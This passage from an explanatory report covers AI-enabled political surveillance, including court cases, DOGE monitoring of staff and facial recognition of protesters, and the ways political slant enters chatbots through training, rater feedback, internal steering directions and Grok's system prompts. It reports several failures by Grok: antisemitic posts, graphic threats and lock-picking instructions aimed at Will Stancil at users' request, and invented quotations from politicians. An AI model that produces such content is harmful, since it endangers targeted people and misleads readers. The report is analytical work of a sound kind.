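| *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (California) | Two parts of immigration law, as applied to protected speech | Unconstitutional on 28 August 2026; no injunction | Government appeal, on a faster timetable, pending in November 2026 |
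| *UAW v. State Department* (New York) | Surveillance of noncitizens' online speech, including by AI | Judge refused to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026 | Continuing |

In the Boston case, Young also ordered a "sanction" that would have helped the associations' members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeals court has suspended it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the associations.

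The California ruling is broader in law but adds little new evidence about what officials did, because Judge Noël Wise relied largely on Young's findings, as CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules* reports. Wise found that both provisions were too vague and violated free speech. Under the statute, only the Supreme Court can issue an injunction against the deportation provision, so she could declare it unconstitutional as applied to protected speech but could not order the government to stop using it. Her earlier ruling, in January 2026, matters for surveillance generally. She accepted that self-censorship from a well-founded fear of enforcement is itself an injury, so people can sue before anyone revokes their visa, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*.

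AI is central only to the New York case. Three unions led by the United Auto Workers (UAW) allege in UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the government can use AI to process the online activity of all 55 million US visa holders. They say the government looks for criticism of Israel, criticism of the Trump administration and remarks making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, among other things. Their evidence includes a purchasing document in which ICE justified buying tools from the company Penlink by saying that manual searches could not feasibly do the same work. The document is good evidence of what the software can do, but it does not show whose posts ICE has searched or why.

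The unions also report that members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and given up leadership posts. These effects can occur even if the software is inaccurate or not running, as long as people believe it works. EFF (2026), the digital rights group helping to represent the unions, called the October decision a victory. The decision was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court has not yet found that the AI surveillance works as the unions allege.

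### Federal employees

There is less evidence that the US government used AI to look for disloyalty among its own staff. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (April 2025) cites two unnamed people who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency about the monitoring. According to them, the appointees said the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, was using AI to search communications, including on Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

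Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used such a system, and the White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly address whether it was monitoring staff.

The sources were describing what managers had been told, so their accounts are better evidence that appointees issued a threat than that any software was reading messages. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, opened an investigation that also covered similar reports about the Department of Veterans Affairs. Federal employees have legal protection against dismissal over their politics, but an employee who never learns they were flagged would find that protection hard to use.

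### Facial recognition and protest in Moscow

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram. A week after the journey, they arrested Glukhin in the metro, and he said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

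In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The court inferred its use from how quickly the police had found him and from the government's failure to deny it or offer another explanation. This approach is sensible, since an agency could otherwise defeat such a claim by keeping no records.

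Lena Masri's 2023 investigation for Reuters examined more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police also used the technology to detain people before they could reach a demonstration.

American investigators used facial recognition to find some of the people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021, most of them Trump supporters. The charges concerned acts such as entering the building and assaulting police officers, whereas Glukhin was charged for the peaceful protest itself. A claim that the Capitol defendants suffered because of their politics would need evidence that the authorities were more lenient towards people who did similar things for another cause.

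### Guessing politics from a face

In Moscow, the software identified Glukhin, whose politics were already clear from his cardboard figure. Some researchers have tested whether software can also infer a person's politics from their face. In *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation from Naturalistic Facial Images* (2021), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had reported their politics on Facebook or a dating website. A face recognition network converted each face into 2,048 numbers. Kosinski then trained a simple statistical model to find which patterns in those numbers were more common among conservatives, and tested it on faces not used in training.

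Given one liberal and one conservative, the model correctly identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance, about 55 per cent for human judges and 66 per cent for a 100-question personality test. Demographics explain part of the result, because older people, men and white people are more often conservative in these countries. When both people in a pair had the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell only to 69 per cent.

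Picking out the conservative in a pair is easier than classifying one person, because exactly one of the two is certain to be conservative. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, 72 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66 per cent on single faces in an evenly divided population. An agency using the model on such a population would misclassify about one person in three.

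Critics object that people choose the angle, expression, glasses and beard in a profile picture, and that these choices may follow social habits that differ between liberals and conservatives. Kosinski found that head angle and expression did help to predict politics. In 2024 he, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang tested 591 people photographed in the laboratory with neutral faces, black T-shirts and no make-up. After controlling for age, sex and ethnicity, they found a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual politics, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Faces therefore seem to give some indication of politics even without deliberate self-presentation, but it is much too weak for judging an individual.

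Critics also object that such research revives physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and may give repressive governments the idea of using it. Kosinski presents the work as a warning about privacy, and he and his critics could both be right. A government looking for dissenters has better data than faces, because Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel had already shown in 2013 that Facebook "likes" could be used to tell the Democrat from the Republican in 85 per cent of pairs.

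### Why most flags can be wrong

As in moderation, mistakes make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when its target is rare, so even a detector much more accurate than Kosinski's can flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 students, of whom 500 have endorsed political violence online. If its classifier catches 90 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 450 students who endorsed violence and 4,975 who did not.

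| | Endorsed violence | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Share of flags | 8% | 92% | 100% |

About 92 per cent of the students the classifier flags are flagged wrongly, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of all students correctly. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

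Human review can help. If reviewers dismiss 90 per cent of the false flags and keep 90 per cent of the true ones, about 498 innocent students remain on the list beside 405 who belong there. The list is far shorter, but more than half the students on it are still wrongly flagged. Review removes no errors if the official approves every referral, as Watson did.

The example also depends on an agreed definition of endorsing violence. If the agency decides that calling Israel an apartheid state qualifies, thousands of students who were counted as not endorsing violence would be counted as having endorsed it. The classifier's flags may then look much more accurate while more people face punishment for lawful speech, so an accuracy figure is of little use without the definition behind it.

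### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice, to deduce their political opinions. The ban also covers inferences about race, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a system that guesses social media users' politics from their photographs so that it can send them political messages. The ban would also apply to a commercial version of Kosinski's model.

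The ban does not apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so police can, for example, sort images by hair colour. The Act's definition also excludes categorisation that is a strictly necessary technical part of another commercial service. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or the military. It also does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research, so Kosinski could still run his study.

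The ban would not cover most of the surveillance described above. Posts and workplace messages are not biometric data, so inferring someone's politics from them is mainly a matter for data protection law, including Article 9 of the GDPR. Recognising a face at an opposition rally is identification, which the ban does not cover, even though it reveals a good deal about the person's politics. A separate rule restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for suspects in serious crimes. Police may search recorded footage under looser conditions.

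In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups argued that this use of facial recognition would breach the EU's AI Act. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not take action against participants.

Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines have been available since August 2025, although several member states were late in appointing the authorities that would impose them. As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have fined anyone for deducing political opinions from biometric data. Member states may decide how far their own public bodies are subject to fines, so a police force that broke the ban might not be fined.

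## How a political slant gets into a language model

A chatbot can lean to one political side without anyone having chosen that. The lean can come from training, the system prompt or the web pages the chatbot retrieves. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of this process. To isolate the effect of one step, researchers need to compare two systems that differ only in that step. Such pairs exist mostly for small models and for companies that publish their instructions.

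### Training text

In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained copies of two small language models on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. They then gave every copy the same political questionnaire. The copies' answers generally shifted towards the side whose text they had just been trained on, and since nothing else differed, the text must have caused the shift. Most of the shifts were small, though. Each copy had already been trained on a lot of general text, so the experiment measured the effect of adding partisan text late in training, not of training on it from the start.

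Elon Musk attributes the left-wing answers he dislikes to the text on the internet. In a July 2025 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing rubbish because "the right doesn't write very much". He gave no figures, and even a count of web pages would not show the political balance of the training text, because developers discard most of what they collect and repeat the parts they value. No major developer is known to have published a test comparing two full-size models trained on politically different text.

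Timoneda and a co-author found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about abortion differently in Polish and in Swedish. Each model was the same in both languages, so the most likely cause is that Polish and Swedish writers tend to say different things about abortion, although fine-tuning in each language may have contributed.

### Written examples

According to Timoneda, fine-tuning a model on about 13,000 questions paired with good answers, or even 1,000, can be enough to make it follow instructions it has never seen.

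Giving a model a political slant can take similarly few resources. In 2024 David Rozado fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 on writing from left-wing or right-wing authors and publications, and each copy scored on the expected side in political tests. The copies started from the same model, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning alone can create a slant.

The evidence is less clear for a commercial product, the Arya chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in two political quizzes, and attributes this to fine-tuning. But Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a Washington Post test in which Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Brookings used Gab's own chatbot, while the Post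 used a programming interface and supplied its own system prompt. If Gab's conservative instructions are in the chatbot's system prompt, the Post may have bypassed them, and Brookings may have been wrong to attribute the answers to fine-tuning. Gab could also have changed the model between the two tests.

### Human ratings

After this, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Further training makes the chatbot favour answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If *β* is the strength of that penalty and training runs to its optimum, the odds of the model choosing one answer over another become:

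odds after = odds before × (raters' odds)^(1/*β*)

Suppose raters prefer the left-leaning of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time, the model starts out equally likely to give either, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of the left-leaning answer become (0.55 ÷ 0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives it about 88 per cent of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model even if nobody wanted a slant. Raters who leaned slightly right would have the opposite effect.

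Early studies suggest that something like this happened. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. According to the summary in *Personality testing of large language models*, the models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, especially the models trained on human feedback. Those models also differed from the others in ways besides the ratings, so the comparison suggests, but does not establish, that the feedback strengthened the lean.

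In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT found that existing reward models, trained on human preferences, scored left-leaning statements above matching right-leaning ones. Reward models that the team trained only to prefer true statements to false ones did the same. The gap was large on climate, where the evidence could explain it, but also on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Training a model to be truthful may well push it further left than the facts justify.

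A newer comparison, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), found no effect from either kind of fine-tuning. It scored models on 20 political role-plays, from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 before instruction tuning and 26.1 afterwards, so its lean apparently came from the earlier training text. But the scores varied so much between role-plays that a real change of about eight points in either direction would also fit the data. The language models used as judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of +15.5, so much of Qwen's apparent lean may come from the scale.

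### A partisan direction inside a model

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested whether a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, represents political party internally. The model processes text in 32 layers, each of which represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed in 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, recorded these lists, and trained a simple statistical model at each layer to predict the author's party. Training produced a direction, which is a set of weights for the 4,096 numbers that gives a high total for Republican tweets and a low one for Democratic tweets.

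At layer 18 the direction had an AUC of 0.945, so a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher total than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time. Kosinski's face model scored 72 per cent on the same kind of measure. Tam's AUC was 0.935 on tweets kept out of the training. When she asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right for only 64.4 per cent of tweets, so its internal activity contains much more party information than its answers do.

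Tam then altered the lists while the model completed 150 prompts. If *h* is the list and *w* the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the two changes are:

- removing the direction: *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*
- pushing along it: *h* + *αw*, where the sign of *α* selects the party

The product *h*·*w* measures how far the list already extends along the direction. The pushes were 15 to 30 per cent of the list's overall size.

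| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed towards Democrats | Pushed towards Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | A step back for patient care | Fairer, more effective coverage | "A nightmare for taxpayers" |
| "Repealing Obamacare would" | A public health crisis | "Reckless", with a quotation from a Democratic senator | Higher costs, with medical associations opposed |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat", with a quotation from Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, though 13 seats would be constitutional |
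| "Bernie Sanders represents" | Vermont in the Senate | The Democrats' progressive wing | "The radical left" |

The model's answers on Medicare for All and Sanders shifted as expected. It opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it, and on the Supreme Court, a push towards the Democrats made it attack an idea that mostly Democrats support. Tam gives examples rather than a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the direction controls the model's stance.

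The intervention also changed the model's answers to some prompts with no obvious politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin and Portland after a push in one direction and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push in the other. Its advice on cars did not noticeably change. Some pushes also led it to invent quotations from real politicians of the matching party. The false accusations against Blackburn and Starbuck arose without any such intervention, but Tam's result suggests that party associations can influence which names appear in a model's fabrications.

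Tam has shown that this model represents the difference between Republican and Democratic writing as a direction that can change what it writes. This alone does not make the model slanted, because any model that can summarise speeches from both parties has to tell them apart, and a direction that runs from one party to the other does not favour either.

Tam also argues that models infer a user's party and reflect it back. Her experiments did not test this, because they used politicians' tweets instead of conversations with users and changed the model's activity artificially. A proper test would measure where ordinary conversations fall along the direction and whether the differences between them are large enough to change the model's answers. Removing the direction left a conservative framing in one answer and liberal framings in others, so the model's lean is not all stored in that direction.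 Tam acknowledges that larger or newer models may encode party differently.

### Grok and the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest stage to isolate, because anyone with access can change the instructions without changing the model. Most of the evidence concerns Grok, which Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. xAI, which develops Grok, has published its system prompts since May 2025. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents repeated changes to these prompts within one week, which users would not see unless they looked for them.

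In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, according to an xAI engineer, an employee had made the change thinking it would help, Musk was not involved, and the company had reversed it. Whoever wrote the instruction plainly meant to protect two political figures, even if the company did not approve it.

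On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and a dog show. Musk had often made similar claims, which the South African government denies. Arab News (2025) quotes the computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who thought someone had "hard-coded" the answer because the replies were so alike. Some replies gave both sides and mentioned that South African courts had rejected the claim, so the slant was mainly in raising the topic in unrelated conversations.

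xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts, review every change and monitor answers around the clock. Grok had meanwhile told a user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", according to SpaceDaily. This is better evidence than Gemini's "confession" about Starbuck, because a system prompt is part of the text a model processes when it answers, and xAI confirmed the change. It is still no evidence of who at xAI knew.

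After users cited an answer about right-wing violence, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

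On 8 July Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". It also insulted Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, the same week.

Users also used Grok to target Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and Democrat who had run for the state legislature and often argued with racists on X. At their request, Grok wrote graphic scenes of his rape and murder and gave instructions for picking the lock on his front door. Stancil counted hundreds of such posts and considered suing, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). He had reason to take the posts seriously, because less than a month earlier a gunman had murdered the Minnesota Democrat Melissa Hortman in her home.

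These users probably chose Stancil in large part because of his politics. Nothing suggests that xAI chose him as a target, and nobody is known to have tested whether Grok would have written the same things about a conservative. The company contributed by releasing a system that complied with requests it had refused days before.

xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying model, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. The update had brought back old instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, reproduces the three that xAI blamed. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. Musk's own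 summary was that Grok had been "too eager to please".

This explanation fits the attacks on Stancil, in which Grok gave hostile users what they asked for. xAI also says it found the lines by removing instructions and rerunning the chatbot. That is the right method, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without the old code. xAI's account still makes the failure sound less political than it was. An instruction about offending the politically correct is politically slanted, and xAI's corrected prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The underlying model also contributed to the failure, since a model with firmer safety training could have refused despite the prompt.

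The New York Times tested the instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times's findings in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok, which lacked the public prompt, gave much more neutral answers. The prompt therefore caused much of the public chatbot's slant. Musk had announced that he wanted different answers, but the prompt was an imprecise way to get them, since it also moved many answers left.

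Outsiders may be able to detect such changes even when a company hides them. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested an auditing method on Grok 4's real prompt and a version of it rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest the method works on long commercial prompts, but this part of the study used only one altered prompt.

### Retrieved sources

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. According to an xAI statement that Willison reproduces, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. If that is accurate, nobody had told Grok to agree with its owner, and the slant came from an unplanned combination of training and web search.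 xAI responded by changing the prompt.

A chatbot that cites conservative sources can still give left-leaning answers. In Brookings' tests, Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but scored left of centre on both quizzes. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question, so the model probably drew on what it had learned in training. Sources should matter more for questions about recent events.

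Complaints about sources come from the right as well. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, counted 20 left-wing and three right-of-centre sources in answers from five chatbots. It classed PBS and Politico as left-wing along with the World Socialist Web Site, so the ratio depends heavily on its labels. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but that figure combines all three, so it is weak evidence of slant. To isolate the effect of sources, researchers would need to give one model the same question with different articles attached.

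### Makers and countries

A study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, in six languages. They then asked each model to rate how favourable its own descriptions were on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). This method avoids asking models for their opinions, but each model rates its own writing, and models may differ in what they rate as favourable.

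Western models were generally more favourable to figures associated with human rights and inclusion, while Chinese models were more favourable to figures associated with state stability and more critical of Chinese dissidents. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, and Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

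The results link a model's slant to its maker but don't identify the cause. Companies in the same country share languages, laws, raters and news sources, any of which could produce the pattern. De Bie says the models match what people commonly perceive as their creators' views, which is a weaker claim than saying they match what the creators believe. The researchers also found that the same model could lean differently in Chinese and in English, which the maker's politics alone can't explain.

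In China, the slant comes partly from the law. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. A technical standard from 2024 applies these rules at several stages of development. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. They must also test the finished model on a bank of questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

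With R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, people could distinguish two of these controls. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre appear and then vanish, which suggested a filter outside the model. People who ran R1 on their own computers had no such filter, but the model still often avoided the subject or repeated the Chinese government's position, so training had built in some of the restriction. The American company Perplexity later retrained R1 to answer such questions.

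### Where Grok stands in 2026

Grok is to the right of its main rivals, but whether it is right-wing in absolute terms depends on the test. In the Post's test in June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet 40 per cent of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post replaced the system prompt, so its result reflects the underlying model more than the chatbot that people use on X. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok scored slightly right of zero, a difference that could be due to chance. But the judges scored a balanced answer at +15.5, which is to the left of zero. Relative to that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right, and its rivals were between 9 and 23 points to the left.

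Grok's position also varies by topic and user. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found Grok 4.3 close to a small OpenAI model on climate change and Ukraine, but more willing to write pro-Israel text. On trans rights, the Post found only right-leaning arguments in Grok's answers. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because this matches Musk's public position, but one matching topic is weak evidence. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 accommodated conservative users on abortion but not liberal users, whom Grok 3 had accommodated.

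### Slant, intention and fact

On 1 December 2026, Vice-President JD Vance argued that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, as Molloy (2026) describes in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. This is a claim about intention, and a left-leaning answer is not enough to support it. The best evidence of intention is an instruction, such as Grok's February prompt or China's list of questions to refuse. No known instruction from a major American developer orders left-wing answers to political questions, and raters and training text could produce such answers without one.

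Some cases involve both a deliberate choice and a mistake. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not intended it to do so in historical scenes. Conservatives were right that the tuning was a deliberate choice with political implications.

An answer can also favour one side because the evidence does. The finding that human activity is warming the planet suits American Democrats, and the finding that nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of energy than coal suits many Republicans. Giving equal weight to the opposite claims would make a model less accurate without making it less biased. Schaul quotes the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall, who points out that most political questions combine facts with values. Whether carbon emissions cause warming is a factual question,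 but whether to tax them also depends on how much someone values present income, future safety and limited government. A one-sided answer about a carbon tax therefore needs a different defence from one about the cause of warming.

An answer can be slanted even when its facts are accurate. When the Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to say without neutral statistics, and the July version answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Several studies have found right-wing violence in the United States to be deadlier. Incident counts and death counts can give different answers, so a model that reports only one of them gives a slanted answer.

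## Testing models with questionnaires and parliamentary votes

Researchers most often measure a model's political slant with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that has been public since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

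### How answers become a position

The test's makers do not publish the formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a formula to the results. They found a weighted sum in which 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing the answer to a single statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points if the statement is economic, or the social score by an average of 0.47 if it is social.

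A few economic answers can change a model's economic score substantially. A program that answered at random would average zero on both scales, but a single attempt would typically land about 2 points from zero on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social one. One economic score of −2 is therefore weak evidence of a left-wing slant.

A model's tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content can also look like a political leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the statements by hand and found that agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 and the left-wing answer to 20, while the other six have no clear political direction. A model that agreed with everything would score right of centre, so a tendency to agree cannot explain why models usually score on the left.

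Constant disagreement could explain some of the models' left-leaning scores. On Törnberg and Schimmel's scale, from −2 to +2, a model that strongly disagreed with every statement would score 2 × (20 − 36) ÷ 62 = −0.52. Of the six models they tested, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42, which is no further left than that. The other five scored between −1.10 and −1.23, too far left for constant disagreement to explain fully.

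Debevc and colleagues report that always choosing "strongly disagree" gives a social score of +4.36, which is authoritarian. The direction is probably a mistake, because an authoritarian would agree with most of the social statements. But the size of the shift shows how much giving the same answer every time can affect the score.

A model can also score left of zero on these scales without being to the left of the public, because zero is not the average voter's position in any particular country and the statements have hardly changed since 2001.

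### Forced choices and free answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a 2024 paper by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, criticised how researchers were using the Political Compass Test. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's four options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also depended on the method used to force a choice and the wording of the statement, and changed again when the models could reply at length.

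People rarely ask chatbots survey questions. Someone who asks whether the rich pay too much tax will usually get several paragraphs, perhaps with arguments on both sides, which a forced "disagree" leaves out. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Tropes* that models repeatedly gave similar written justifications even when they chose different options. The chosen option can therefore be a poor summary of the text a user would read.

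*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test. It accepts that fixed choices lose much of the detail, but argues that they make large comparisons manageable and that different questionnaires tend to show a model leaning the same way. These are good reasons to use the test to compare one model under different prompts, but weaker reasons to use it to describe what users see. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly score free-form answers instead.

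Free answers do not necessarily bring a model closer to the centre. In one test, Debevc and colleagues had models write a reply in English and then pick the option that matched it. With reasoning mode on, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian this way than when they picked an option directly. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

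### One test in 300 versions

The main part of the study tested four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. For each model, Debevc and colleagues drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text, answer labels and answer order. They recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four answers, which is more informative than its top choice alone.

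Most of the models scored libertarian-left on average. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre because its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction on half of the statements, as random answers would, rather than because they were moderate. The largest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers to 71 per cent of the economic statements and right-leaning answers to the rest.

The position moved considerably with the way the researchers asked:

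| Change | Effect on the −10 to +10 scales |
|---|---|
| Different prompt language | Often 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Qwen's reasoning mode on instead of off | 0.3 points to the left |
| Instruction to accept each statement's premise, in chat | 0.6 to 3.1 points towards authoritarian |
| Gemma 3 12B told to act as a Marxist | Economic score from −2.7 to −7.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B told to favour laissez-faire | Economic score from −2.7 to +6.9 |

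Changing the language alone would rarely move a model such as Gemma 3 12B across the economic centre. Instructing models to accept the premise and not to apply "a safety filter" had a much larger effect on the social score. It raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale. The test counts rejecting that claim as libertarian, although most conservatives reject it too. Part of the models' libertarian score may therefore come from safety training against racism rather than from a preference for one side of ordinary party politics.

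A similar problem appeared when the researchers told models to act as authoritarian left-wingers. Excluding the smallest model, 74 per cent of the models' economic answers were left-wing, but only 48 per cent of their social answers were authoritarian. In this role, the largest Gemma model rejected racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. Many real authoritarian communists would have said the same, so the test may be partly at fault.

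Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political roles changed how the models did other tasks. On 13,320 examples of possible hate speech, the roles had a modest effect on the probability that a model called a text hateful, but who the text was about mattered more. Averaged over the models, a hateful text about LGBTQ+ people scored higher than a harmless one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for texts about women.

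The second task was to decide whether a debate topic expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles all reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist role reduced it by about 3. There were only 30 topics, so the differences between the four political roles mean little. But a company that gives its classifier a partisan role can expect more mistakes, and the company cannot predict those mistakes from the role's position on the political compass.

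### Comparing models with political parties

Real parties offer a better reference point than the centre of a political compass. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against each motion, with the option to abstain on Spanish ones. They calculated how often each model's votes matched each party's.

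In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. In the Netherlands, they often agreed with the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, and agreed least with Forum for Democracy and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom.

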